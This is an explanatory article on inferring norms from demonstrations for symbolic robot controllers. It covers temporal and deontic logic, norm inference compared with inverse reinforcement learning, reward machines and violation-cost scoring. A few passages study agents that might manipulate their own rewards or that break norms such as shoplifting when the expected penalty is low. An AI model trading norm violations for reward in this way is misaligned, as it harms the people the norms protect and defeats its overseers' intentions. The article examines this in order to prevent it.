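# Learning Normative Constraints from Human Demonstrations for Symbolic Robot Controllers

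## What does it mean to learn a norm from demonstrations and put it in a robot's program?

In robotics and artificial intelligence research, learning norms from demonstrations means having a program infer the rules that people or other agents appear to follow in recordings of them doing a task. The program writes those rules as logical formulas that a robot's planning software can apply when choosing actions. Typical examples are that a carer touches a patient only with the patient's consent, and that a delivery robot on a pavement keeps its distance from pedestrians. Many such rules have no official text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as social rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden in different situations. Its examples range from theft and promise-breaking to how close to stand to someone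 in conversation.

A machine can do its job well and still miss these rules. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) built 550 simulated everyday scenes in which an agent could reach its goal either by keeping or by breaking a norm that the instructions left out. Three general-purpose AI models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) planned the agent's actions. They reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and kept the norm in 24.7%. In the scenes about washing used dishes, they reached the goal in 64.7% of trials but never kept the norm. Stating the applicable rule outright raised overall compliance to 63.8%, so a good part of the failure came from not identifying which rule applied. The models were given no demonstrations, only a picture, a goal and a list of possible actions.

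### Norms, goals, preferences and safety limits

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a certain context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. This demand separates a norm from a widespread habit. Queuing to order coffee is a norm, for example, but putting milk in the coffee is only a habit, because people don't demand it of each other.

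Goals, preferences, norms and physical safety limits are easy to confuse, but a household has examples of each. Getting the used cups into the dishwasher is a goal, a state the robot should bring about. Milk in the coffee is a preference, and a robot that forgets it disappoints someone without wronging anyone. Keeping quiet while somebody sleeps is a norm. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, uses this example to show that present voice assistants cannot recognize that they should not announce the weather to a sleeping owner. A cap on the force with which a robot's arm may press against a person is a physical safety limit, which depends on what a body can bear, regardless of what the community expects.

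Engineers take safety limits from measurements and technical standards, but even the standards can lack the necessary numbers. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a draft revision of the international standard, deals with the conditions of physical contact between people and robots. In the edition it will replace, ISO (2014) noted that no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed for collisions.

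Researchers disagree somewhat about what sustains a norm. *NormGym* (2026), a benchmark in which a newcomer has to learn a group's local rules, ties norms to the responses that violations provoke. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of the definition because a community might follow a norm so faithfully that nobody ever has to punish a violation. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which emphasizes expectations and holds that people prefer to conform provided they expect certain things of others. The dispute matters for a learning program because a recording can show that people queue, but the evidence that they demand it of each other is mostly frowns and complaints, which are rare in recordings of well-behaved people.

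### How a symbolic controller reaches a decision

A symbolic controller is a robot program that chooses actions by reasoning over explicit statements about the world. In Robohub's *Task Planning in robotics* (2022), the engineer Sebastian Castro gives the example of a robot that must move an apple from a shelf to a table. The program starts with a few facts: the robot is at the table, its hand is empty, and the apple is at the shelf. The goal is a single statement, that the apple is at the table.

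The robot has three actions. Each has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can act, and effects, which change the facts. To *move*, the robot must be at the starting place; afterwards it is at the destination and no longer at the start. To *pick* something up, it needs an empty hand and must be where the object is. To *place* an object, the robot must be holding it; afterwards the hand is empty and the object is at the robot's location.

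Planning is then a search. From the table, the robot can only move to the shelf. At the shelf, it can pick up the apple or go back. Going back leads to a state the search has already visited, so the planner drops that branch. It continues until it reaches a state where the goal statement is true. The plan is the sequence of actions that led there: move, pick, move, place.

This description leaves out who owns the apple. If it belongs to a resident who has not offered it, the planner will still return the same four steps, because the preconditions cover only what is physically possible. A programmer could add "the owner has agreed" as a precondition of *pick*, and the planner would then have to make that statement true first, for instance by including a step that asks the owner. The added precondition is a normative constraint, which is a norm in a form that a controller can use to rule out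 or require behaviour. Normative constraints can also be put in places other than preconditions.

Symbolic controllers come in several families:

- Classical planners search as in the apple example, usually over descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, designed to express the "physics" of a domain without any advice on which actions to use.
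- Golog programs are sketches of a procedure with some choices left open, which an interpreter fills in by reasoning about the effects of actions.
- Belief-desire-intention agents keep explicit records of what they take to be true, what they want and what they have committed themselves to, and they respond to events with ready-made recipes from a plan library.
- Answer set programs state a problem as logical rules, and a solver computes the sets of statements that satisfy the rules, each of which can encode a plan.

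### States, trajectories and propositions

The robot in the apple example never drops anything. To allow for mishaps, researchers commonly use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the outcomes of actions can depend on chance. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, write an MDP as a list of seven components, ⟨S, U, A, P, s₀, Π, L⟩. S is a finite set of states and U a finite set of actions; A(s) gives the actions available in state s, and s₀ is the state in which the agent starts. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

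The last two components connect the model to logic. Π is a set of propositions, which are statements such as "the goods are paid for" that are true or false in each state. The labelling function L gives the set of propositions that are true in each state. An ordinary MDP also assigns a numerical reward to each step, but Kasenberg and Scheutz omit rewards because their problem doesn't require them.

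A trajectory records one passage through the model, (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), and so on up to a final state. A demonstration is a trajectory from someone the researchers assume is following the norms. In one of Kasenberg and Scheutz's examples, a vacuum-cleaning robot starts with five units of dirt on the floor and three units of charge in the battery. It vacuums twice, docks when one unit of charge is left, waits, undocks with the battery back at three, and vacuums again. After ten steps, one unit of dirt remains. The demonstrator was software that planned its behaviour to satisfy a rule the researchers had chosen.

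This example has one proposition for the room being clean, one for the battery being dead, and one for each action, which is true if the robot has just performed that action. The room is never clean and the battery is never dead during the recording, so the only thing that changes in the labels from step to step is the robot's last action. The labels don't show the battery's charge rising and falling, which a human observer would notice at once.

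### Rules about time

Norms often concern order and duration, which facts about a single moment cannot capture. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses these by adding four operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not".

| Operator | Meaning | Everyday rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | p is true at the next step | After knocking, wait | G(knock → X wait) |
| G p (always) | p is true now and at every later step | Never speak while the resident is asleep | G ¬(speak ∧ asleep) |
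| F p (eventually) | p is true now or at some later step | The used dishes get washed at some point | F dishesWashed |
| p U q (until) | p stays true until q is true | Do not leave the shop until the goods are paid for | ¬leave U paid |

On the standard reading, p U q also requires that q eventually happens. That may suit the shop, but it does not suit consent, because ¬touch U consent is false of a robot that never touches a patient who never consents, even though that robot has done nothing wrong. The norm has to be written as (¬touch U consent) ∨ G ¬touch instead. Another complication is that LTL formulas apply to infinite sequences, while recordings end. No finite recording can refute F dishesWashed or establish G ¬(speak ∧ asleep), so every inference method needs some convention about what happens after the last step.

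Signal temporal logic (STL) extends the same idea to measured quantities such as speed or distance. A rule might require a robot to stay at least 1.2 metres from the nearest pedestrian throughout a walk. STL gives both a true or false result and a margin, which here is the smallest value of the distance minus 1.2 during the walk. A closest approach of 1.5 metres gives a margin of +0.3, and one of 0.9 metres gives −0.3.

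Deontic operators mark obligation, permission and prohibition. O p means that p ought to be the case, and P p means that p is permitted. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on norm-following agents, gives the usual equivalences: p is permitted exactly when ¬p is not obligatory (P p ↔ ¬O ¬p), and forbidden exactly when ¬p is obligatory. Alcaraz writes prohibition as F, which means "eventually" in LTL; writing O ¬p avoids the clash. A condition follows a bar, so O(p | q) is an obligation to see to p if q is the case.

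The deontic operators express obligations, which LTL lacks. An obligation not to speak remains an obligation when somebody breaks it, whereas the LTL formula G ¬speak describes a course of events in which nobody speaks, and becomes false as soon as somebody does.

### From recordings to constraints

With these pieces in hand, the work falls into five stages. Researchers record behaviour, label it with propositions, search for rules that fit, enforce the rules in a controller, and judge the result. (Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same kind of recording but infers a reward function instead of a rule.)

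Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, go through all five stages in a simulated supermarket, using a software shopper instead of people as the demonstrator. For the task of walking to the shopping baskets, they trained the shopper by trial and error, subtracting 50 points for every norm violation, and then recorded 1,000 of its trajectories. They described each state only by a position on a grid. The search treated an action as obligatory in a state if it was the only one recorded there. If several actions were recorded, all of them were permitted. Any action not recorded in a state was forbidden there. This gave an obligatory action in 278 of the 349 squares from which the shopper still had somewhere to go.

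A new learner then had to find its way to the baskets using only obligatory and permitted actions. It succeeded almost every time from the start of training and broke no norms, whereas a learner without the restriction needed about 1,500 practice rounds to become reliable. The absence of violations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new learner could only repeat moves from recordings of a norm-abiding shopper, in a world where every action succeeds. Many of the 278 "obligations" may also not be obligations, since, as Scheutz and Little point out, an action that appears obligatory might just be the best one for getting the task done.

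The researchers also supplied a good deal of human knowledge before the search began. They wrote twelve monitors, small programs that each detect violations of one norm, such as shoplifting or coming too close to another shopper. The monitors supplied the penalties that made the demonstrator behave well, and the simulation also uses them to count violations.

Human input of this sort is normal in the field, and choosing the propositions is probably the largest part of it. Kasenberg and Scheutz fix the list in advance, so their method cannot find a formula that mentions a battery that is merely low. Propositions such as "consent" or "theft" are harder because no sensor detects them directly. Alcaraz uses what legal and social philosophers call constitutive norms, rules by which one thing counts as another, which people must also write. For example, leaving a shop with an item without paying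 counts as stealing it, unless the person is the shop's manager.

In the *NormAct* experiments, Gemini 3 Pro's compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1% when Zhao and colleagues gave it a human-written description of the relevant objects and their positions, without naming any norm. When they instead gave it five general norms retrieved from a large collection, compliance rose only to 24.5%. The comparison is rough because they did not check whether the retrieved norms were relevant, but it suggests that a large part of behaving appropriately is knowing what to look at.

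People also choose the demonstrators. Scheutz and Little assume that everyone they observe follows the same norms, and their search rule has no safeguard if this is false. If a single shopper walks past the checkout without paying, the learner treats that step as permitted, or even as obligatory if nobody else was recorded in that state.

Finally, people decide what form a rule may take. In their experiments, Kasenberg and Scheutz searched only formulas that begin with "always". The part of Scheutz and Little's method that looks for general norms produces only statements that something must become true, or become false, at some point in the task. For example, it found that a shopper must get a basket, pick up items, pay and leave. "Always keep the exit clear" does not fit that form, although one of their monitors checks for that rule.

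## Why infer rules and not a reward function?

Restricting the form of a rule assumes that rules are the right thing to infer, but many researchers infer reward functions instead. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step from a state s, through an action a, to a next state s′. In reinforcement learning, a program uses trial and error to look for behaviour that maximizes the sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over all time steps t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from an MDP without rewards and a set of demonstrations, and looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be close to optimal.

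Suppose people crossing a kitchen all walk around a wet patch on the floor. The straight line would be shorter, so an IRL program will give the wet squares a lower reward than the dry ones. A robot that plans with these rewards will also avoid the patch when it enters by a door that nobody used in the recordings. However, more than one reward function can fit the same recordings. A reward of zero everywhere fits any recording because it makes all behaviour equally good, so every IRL method needs a further principle for choosing among the candidates.

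*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes why Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell were interested in inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines a reward function they could use to behave successfully. They thought a reward function often described behaviour much more concisely than a list of what to do in each state.

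Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark later proposed using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to teach machines human values. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) summarizes their reasons. Explicit rules seemed too rigid to work across many kinds of task, and utility functions alone could not reproduce something as adaptable as a body of law. A machine trained by ordinary reinforcement learning might also manipulate its own rewards. With IRL, people would instead behave as they wanted the machine to behave, and it would infer their goals.

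### The case against relying on rewards

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, of Tufts University, doubt that behaviour alone is enough to learn norms from. One carer who finds a patient in pain calls a nurse, while another rushes over and holds the patient's hand. Both follow the same norm, but their observed actions contradict each other. People also expect an agent to be able to give reasons for what it does, such as that it is standing in line for a ticket, and a reward function doesn't contain reasons.

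Mistakes in a reward function are hard to correct because it has no separate rules, so the owner of a misbehaving robot cannot find the faulty one and delete it. Alcaraz similarly criticizes IRL for embedding norms in the learned reward instead of extracting them.

Arnold and colleagues illustrate the problem with a shop. An agent can buy a trinket for $30 that is worth $60 to it, or steal it and incur a penalty of 100 if caught. Buying earns 30, while stealing earns 60 minus 100 times the probability of being caught, so stealing is the better choice whenever that probability is below 30%, ignoring a tiny charge for time spent in the shop. An IRL program that watches such agents will learn to shoplift. A program that infers rules would learn the same thing, because the agents it watches steal. But Arnold and colleagues think that if the rules are explicit, people could later persuade the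 robot not to steal.

Their objection about transfer is weaker. They accept that IRL can generalize to states nobody demonstrated, but point out that the learner doesn't control which states it sees, so it may never learn what is right in some of them. A program that infers rules has the same problem. Rewards can also transfer well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites the success of rewards in guiding self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings, and a 2022 proof that transfer is guaranteed if the environments' transition probabilities differ enough.

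Some evidence suggests that logical rules transfer better than numerical functions. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) learned temporal-logic constraints from expert trajectories in four simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. Their method led to fewer violations than competing constraint learners, and they transferred one learned constraint to a real robot arm that had to push a peg into a shallow hole. However, the task rewards were known in advance, so the experiments did not compare learning rules with learning rewards.

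The most technical objection to reward functions is that norms can depend on history. Arnold and colleagues describe a world with three states in a row, left, middle and right, in which each move takes the robot to an adjacent state. After being on the left, the robot must go to the middle and then to the right. After being on the right, it must go to the middle and then not to the right. The correct action in the middle therefore depends on where the robot has just come from.

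A reward function of the form R(s, a, s′) cannot produce this behaviour, because some policy with one fixed action per state always maximizes it. Such a policy makes the wrong choice on nearly every visit to the middle state, because its fixed action there keeps bringing the robot back from the side where that action is wrong. Arnold and colleagues say that any such policy breaks the norms half the time, but achieving that rate requires choosing by coin toss in the middle state.

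### The care robot

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) illustrates the point about history with an experiment. A robot looks after a sick person who sometimes signals consent to care and sometimes withdraws it. At each step, the robot either gives care or doesn't. The state consists of three propositions: careGiven (the robot gave care at the previous step), consentGiven and consentWithdrawn (the person is giving that signal now). The two signals cannot occur together, so there are six possible states. Each signal has a 10% probability at every step, and the person always signals a change of mind.

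The norm in LTL is:

G((consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → ((¬X careGiven) U consentGiven)))

In words, whenever the person gives consent, the robot must give care at every step until the person withdraws consent. Whenever the person withdraws consent, the robot must give no care until the person consents again. The formula uses X because an action taken now makes careGiven true only at the next step. The strict reading of "until" causes no problem here because both signals keep recurring.

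When the person gives no signal, which is most of the time, the robot should give care if the last signal was consent, even if that was ten steps ago, and leave the person alone if it was a withdrawal. Neither consentGiven nor consentWithdrawn is true at that moment, so Kasenberg and colleagues conclude that the current state does not contain the information the robot needs.

The demonstrator was a software planner that already had the formula. In each of 500 trials, it produced 30 trajectories of 30 steps. A standard IRL program inferred a reward function from them, and a robot following the best policy for that reward produced 30 of its own. In every trial, the robot acted wrongly in 30% to 70% of the steps, either giving care without consent or withholding it when the person wanted it.

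The result is real, but it doesn't support the conclusion Kasenberg and colleagues draw from it, because careGiven retains some information about the last signal. A robot that obeys each signal when it comes, and otherwise repeats its last action, will follow the norm perfectly using only the six states. The problem was that the IRL program could assign only one reward to each state, and in this world the next state depends only on the robot's action and on chance. Whichever action leads to better states on average is therefore the better action everywhere, so the best policy is either to always give care or to never give it, unless the two actions are equally good. In all of these cases the robot is right about half the time, which fits the reported range.

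The general definition of IRL allows rewards for combinations of state and action, and such a reward could have produced the right behaviour, so the experiment is good evidence only against rewards on single states. The three-state world from 2017 is the better argument about history.

Kasenberg and colleagues also did not really test the two methods against each other. They did not show norm inference finding the consent norm. They write that it could "in principle", since LTL can express the norm, but that the search would take a long time in practice because the formula is so complex.

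### Could the robot be given a memory?

Kasenberg and colleagues argue that adding the person's current preference to the state, an obvious fix, would require the designer to know in advance which parts of the past matter to a norm the robot has yet to learn, which is almost the same as knowing the norm. If the designer stored the whole past to be safe, the robot would never be in the same state twice, so it could not generalize from anything it saw.

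Both answers are sound, but there is a simple option in between. For each pair of opposite signals, a designer could store which came last. This requires no knowledge of any particular norm, and it would have been enough for the consent norm. It would fail for norms that depend on counts or longer sequences, such as one requiring the robot to stop offering help after three refusals.

The designer has also done much of the work by supplying the propositions consentGiven and consentWithdrawn. Kasenberg and colleagues concede this but reply that IRL usually depends on hand-picked features too. They suggest that neural networks might extract propositions from raw sensor data, though this could make the system harder to interpret.

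The program could instead learn what to remember. Norm inference does this by translating each candidate formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of internal states as it reads the propositions step by step. For the consent norm, the automaton mainly has to keep track of which signal came last. Kasenberg and colleagues admit that other programs could learn a memory and a reward function together, perhaps with recurrent neural networks, which carry a summary of past inputs forward, but they object that nobody could read such a memory. The objection about history therefore applies only to rewards without memory.

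### Looking for norms where there are none

A learner often can't tell whether a demonstrator is following a norm or pursuing a reward. Kasenberg and colleagues' "normative wager" is that norm inference is therefore the safer choice if it works for both kinds of demonstrator and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works only for those pursuing a reward. They assume that IRL works for reward-driven demonstrators and test whether norm inference also works for them.

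The experiment used 50 grid worlds of 16 cells, each with a random reward. In each world, a software agent computed the best policy and demonstrated it in 30 trajectories of 30 steps, slipping in a wrong direction 20% of the time. Norm inference then searched for formulas about which cell the agent was in. A second agent planned its behaviour to satisfy each formula that no other formula beat on both brevity and fit. In many cases this agent earned about as much reward as the demonstrator. The test may have been easy, because an agent with fixed rewards for places tends to head for a good cell and stay near it, and a short formula about being in that cell would describe this fairly well.

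Kasenberg and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to explain why the method should work. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do: from its physical make-up, from the purpose of its design, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions. He called the third the intentional stance, and held that it can be useful even for a thing that has no beliefs. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that inferring a norm is a similar strategy, because it attributes to the demonstrator some memory and an objective that people can state and discuss.

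This is a reasonable defence of using norm inference to predict behaviour, but it is less helpful for finding out what a community requires. The program found "norms" in all 50 worlds even though none of the demonstrators had any, so finding a formula that fits is not evidence that a norm exists. A defender of IRL can also appeal to Dennett, since working out what somebody wants involves the intentional stance as much as working out what rule they follow.

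### Rewards with memory

Reward machines, which researchers were studying by 2018, add memory to the reward function. A reward machine has a set of nodes, one of which is the starting node. One function, δᵤ, gives the next node from the current node and the propositions that are now true, and another, δᵣ, gives the reward. Consent needs only two nodes, "care" and "leave alone". The signal consentGiven moves the machine to "care", consentWithdrawn moves it to "leave alone", and without a signal it stays at the same node. The reward is 1 if the robot's last action matches the node and 0 otherwise. A robot that knows both the state and the node needs no other memory. The machine is essentially the automaton used in norm inference, with numerical rewards added.

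The theory partly supports both sides. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that memoryless reward functions cannot express some tasks. *Reward Machines* (2020) shows that a machine with one node can express any memoryless reward function, and that machines with more nodes can reward the same step differently after different histories. This works only if a regular expression (a finite pattern of the kind used in text searches) can distinguish the histories. Neither reward machines nor LTL can keep an unlimited count of visits to a place.

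Learning a reward machine from behaviour is harder than writing one. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) reasons that if a demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two histories, those histories must have led to different nodes of the machine. The method collects all such pairs of histories, then uses a logic solver to look for the smallest machine in which the two histories in each pair lead to different nodes. Ordinary IRL then infers the rewards.

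The learned machine is provably equivalent to the true one if the program is given the demonstrator's behaviour after every history of up to |S|u² steps, where |S| is the number of states and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. For a robot patrolling four rooms in a 16-cell grid, this limit is 256 steps, although six were enough in practice. The demonstrator was software, and the program received its exact action probabilities instead of recordings.

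One of their examples is discouraging for anyone interested in norms, because it involves a kind of prohibition that many norms share. The robot had to stack blocks without passing through a certain arrangement, and more than 1,000 different machines fitted its behaviour. The demonstrator acted at random both after completing the task properly and after passing through the bad arrangement, because it could no longer affect its reward in either case. It was therefore impossible to tell from its later behaviour which had happened.

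Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, also dropped the assumption that the propositions are known. In a simulated warehouse, their program correctly grouped the cells into a pick-up point, a drop-off point, a danger zone and everything else. The groups had no names, so a person would still have to recognize which one is dangerous. In the patrol task, comparing all histories produced 414 million pairs. When the program chose which histories to ask about, it needed 292,000 pairs and still recovered the true machine in almost all trials. Shehab and colleagues call this work a foundational step and not yet a complete practical solution. Scale is a general problem, and *FORM* (2025) notes that learning a reward machine quickly becomes infeasible as the number of nodes or observable events grows.

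*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) implements the recurrent memory that Kasenberg and colleagues had in mind. It assumes that a demonstrator switches among a few reward functions, and trains a recurrent network to estimate from the history which one applies. The model recovered three intentions (finding water, going home and exploring) from the behaviour of ten thirsty mice in a labyrinth, and predicted new behaviour better than a program that stores a fixed stretch of history. It also recovered the phases of approaching, grasping, carrying and idling from people steering robot arms. A person can read the reward map for each intention. However, the norm in the consent example is a rule about when to switch, and the model encodes such rules in a network with about 50,000 parameters, where they are hard to read.

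The objection that reward functions are unreadable is also weaker than it was. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write reward functions as Python code and improve them until they scored the demonstrated states above other states. In a set of maze tasks, it achieved a 92% success rate with eight software-generated demonstrations per task, against 31% for an older method with 2,000 per task. It also learned rewards for setting timers and using a stopwatch from recordings of people using Android phones. But each function takes a single state as input, so it has no memory beyond what that state contains. Among these systems, only those with near-complete knowledge of a software agent's behaviour learned a readable memory, while those that learned from people or animals have either no memory or one that is hard to read.

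### Norms as prices

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that even a reward function with a perfect, readable memory can represent a norm only as a penalty, which an agent will accept if it has enough to gain. A driver in a hurry may accept a speeding fine, and most people tolerate that, but a norm against fraud or breach of confidence is supposed to rule out the gain as a reason for the act. The paper is about training AI agents by reward, but its argument also applies to a robot that plans with an inferred reward function. The shoplifting agent, for example, steals whenever the expected penalty is low enough.

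Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (a different system with the same name), object more generally to combining norms and goals in a single policy, because nobody can test or contest the norms separately. They propose one module that determines what is permitted and another that pursues the goal within those limits. They also criticize purely rule-based systems for needing a complete set of rules in advance and adapting badly to context.

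That last criticism is the main argument for inferring a reward function instead. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends IRL over brittle hand-coded rules for learning, unlearning and maintaining social norms. It doesn't test this proposal, and it overlooks the option of learning the rules. *HAVA* (Varys, 2025) takes a middle position, combining written rules for legal and safety norms with learned representations of social ones. It weights an agent's rewards by a "reputation" based on how well the agent has complied with both, so violations reduce the rewards but remain possible.

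Writing a norm as a formula doesn't by itself stop a robot from trading violations for task reward. Norm inference also assigns violations a number, called the violation cost, based on how many time steps one would have to ignore for the formula to hold. If a robot subtracts this cost from its task reward, a large enough reward can still outweigh a violation. Arnold and colleagues instead recommend a strict order, in which the robot first finds the actions that best satisfy the norms and then chooses the most rewarding among them. A reward learner could adopt the same order by keeping separate rewards for norms and tasks. But as Baum and colleagues point out, a strict order applies the same priorities in every context. For example, a robot that ranks silence at night above all its tasks would not wake anyone to report a fire.

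## How can a temporal rule be inferred from behaviour?

A program that infers a norm has to decide which of many candidate formulas best accounts for the recorded behaviour. Checking only whether the behaviour satisfies a formula can't distinguish a demonstrator who slips once from one who ignores the rule throughout, and every recording satisfies an empty formula such as "always true". To address both problems, the algorithm that Kasenberg and Scheutz published in 2017 measures how badly behaviour breaks a formula, compares the result with the same measurement for an agent acting at random, and favours short formulas.

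### Turning a formula into a memory

The program first translates the candidate formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton. The automaton has a set Q of internal states, a starting state q₀, a function δ that gives the next internal state, and a list of pairs (Fin, Inf) of sets of internal states. An infinite sequence satisfies the formula if, for at least one pair, the automaton visits the states in Fin only finitely often and some state in Inf infinitely often.

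An automaton for "always p" needs only two internal states. It starts in "unbroken" and stays there while p is true. The first time p is false, it moves to "broken", which it can never leave. The rule about paying before leaving the shop needs three states: "not yet paid", "paid" and "left without paying".

The program then combines the automaton with the MDP into a product whose states are pairs (s, q), where s is a state of the world and q is a state of the automaton. Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and with probability zero otherwise. The product state of a shopper at the door therefore depends on whether the automaton has registered a payment, even if the MDP keeps no record of payments.

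The product is an ordinary MDP whose states also record the part of the past that matters to this formula. Each candidate formula needs a new product, which can have up to |S| × |Q| states.

### Counting violations

The violation cost of a trajectory τ under a formula φ is the smallest discounted number of time steps that one would have to delete for the rest of the trajectory to satisfy φ:

Viol(τ, φ) = min Σ γᵗ, summed over the deleted steps t

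Suppose the rule is "always p", the discount factor γ is 0.9, and p is false only at steps 1 and 3, counting from 0.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | false | true | false | true |
| Delete the step? | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cost | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0 |

Deleting steps 1 and 3 leaves a trajectory in which p is always true, and no smaller deletion does. The cost is 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629. Discounting keeps the sum finite for endless trajectories, but it makes a late violation count less than an early one, which has no obvious moral basis.

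Trying every possible set of deletions would take far too long. Instead, Kasenberg and Scheutz add a choice to each step of the product. Either the automaton updates as usual at no cost, or it ignores the step and stays in the same internal state at a cost of 1. The expected cost V of following a policy π then comes from repeating this update until the values settle:

V(s, q) ← Σₐ π(a | s, q) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · min{1 + γV(s′, q), γV(s′, δ(q, L(s′)))}

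The first term in the braces is the cost of ignoring the new state s′, and the second is the cost of letting the automaton register it. Some product states, such as those with "broken", make the formula impossible to satisfy. The program fixes their cost at 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example. Without this penalty, the computed cost of never ignoring anything would always be zero.

The program works forward through a recording one step at a time. At each step, it stores the lowest-penalty way of reaching every internal state the automaton could be in. It assumes that the demonstrator acts at random after the recording ends. Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that this is probably false, but assuming continued obedience would make every candidate rule look better than the evidence warrants.

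### Outcomes and attempts

With m recordings, the simplest score for a formula is their total violation cost minus m times the expected violation cost of acting at random. Lower scores are better. The formula "always true" is never violated, so it scores zero, while a formula that the demonstrator satisfies and a random agent usually breaks gets a large negative score.

This score depends only on what happened, which can be unfair to a demonstrator with bad luck. A carer who rings the doctor every evening and never gets through has failed to keep the doctor informed, although an observer could tell what the carer was trying to do. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore define a second score based on actions. The program uses the reading of each recording with the lowest violation cost to work out which product state the demonstrator was in at every step, and lists the actions taken in each state.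 The second score is based on a hypothetical agent that picks at random from the actions listed for its current state, or from all available actions if that state never came up. The score is this agent's expected violation cost minus that of a fully random agent.

The length of a formula is the number of symbols in it, not counting brackets. The algorithm scores length and fit separately and looks for formulas that are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other formula in the same run is better on both. The designer then chooses among them.

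Kasenberg and Scheutz searched for formulas using genetic programming, which treats each formula as a tree of symbols. The search starts with a population of 100 formulas and makes new ones by swapping branches between two trees or changing part of one. The better formulas survive into the next generation. Each run lasted 50 generations, and they repeated every search 20 times. The method swaps branches without regard to what the formulas mean, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length, so they expect such a search to find simple formulas more readily than complex ones.

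### SlimChance and CleaningWorld

The first test world, SlimChance, has a good state and a bad state. The action *try* leads to the good state 1% of the time and otherwise to the bad one, while *notry* always leads to the bad state. The true rule was "always good". A software demonstrator produced three recordings of ten steps each, choosing *try* at every step and reaching the good state once.

The true rule was Pareto efficient in all 20 runs when rules were scored by actions, but in only two when they were scored by outcomes. In the other 18, "always false", a rule that nobody can satisfy, won with essentially the same score as the true rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz attribute this to outcome scoring ignoring actions. The tie is still odd, because a random agent violates an impossible rule as much as the demonstrator does, so the rule should gain nothing from comparing the two.

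The action score also depended on the preference for short formulas to find the true rule. On fit alone, the true rule would have ranked below a weaker one, "At any time, the state is good now or at the next step", which scored −0.94 against the true rule's −0.46 (lower is better). Each lucky success satisfies the weaker rule for two steps instead of one, which roughly doubles the benefit of trying.

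The vacuum-cleaning robot is in the second world, CleaningWorld, which has 77 states and five actions. The software demonstrator followed the rule G((X vacuum) U roomClean), which requires the robot to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. Nothing in this world happens by chance, so the three recordings were identical. The search generated the intended formula but never returned it, because a shorter formula fitted better.

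| Formula | Meaning | Length | Score by actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| G roomClean | The room is always clean | 2 | −72.74 |
| G F roomClean | The room is clean again and again | 3 | −75.16 |
| G((X vacuum) U roomClean) | Keep vacuuming until the room is clean | 5 | −75.11 |

The first two were efficient in all 20 runs under both scores. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that "the room is always clean" may describe the robot better than the rule it was following, since it is simpler and leads to the same behaviour. But the room is dirty in every recorded state. The formula's score comes from what the program assumes will happen after the recording stops, when only one unit of dirt is left and even random actions may remove it.

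The choice of formula matters a great deal for a norm, though it hardly matters for predicting this robot in this room. If somebody else were already cleaning, a robot following the second formula would not have to vacuum, while one following the third would. More recordings of the same room could not have distinguished the two formulas, because the recordings would all have been the same. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a learner could instead ask for demonstrations in altered worlds, but they did not try this.

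The CleaningWorld search took about nine hours per run with the action score and more than five with the outcome score. Each update of the violation cost takes time proportional to |S|² × |Q| × |U|, so Kasenberg and Scheutz call the method "certainly intractable" for much larger worlds. They also concede that IRL could probably have solved both examples faster. The method assumes that the learner knows all the transition probabilities and that no other agents are present, a severe restriction because most norms concern how to treat others. It also does not settle how to weigh several norms against each other.

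### Rules as combinations of templates

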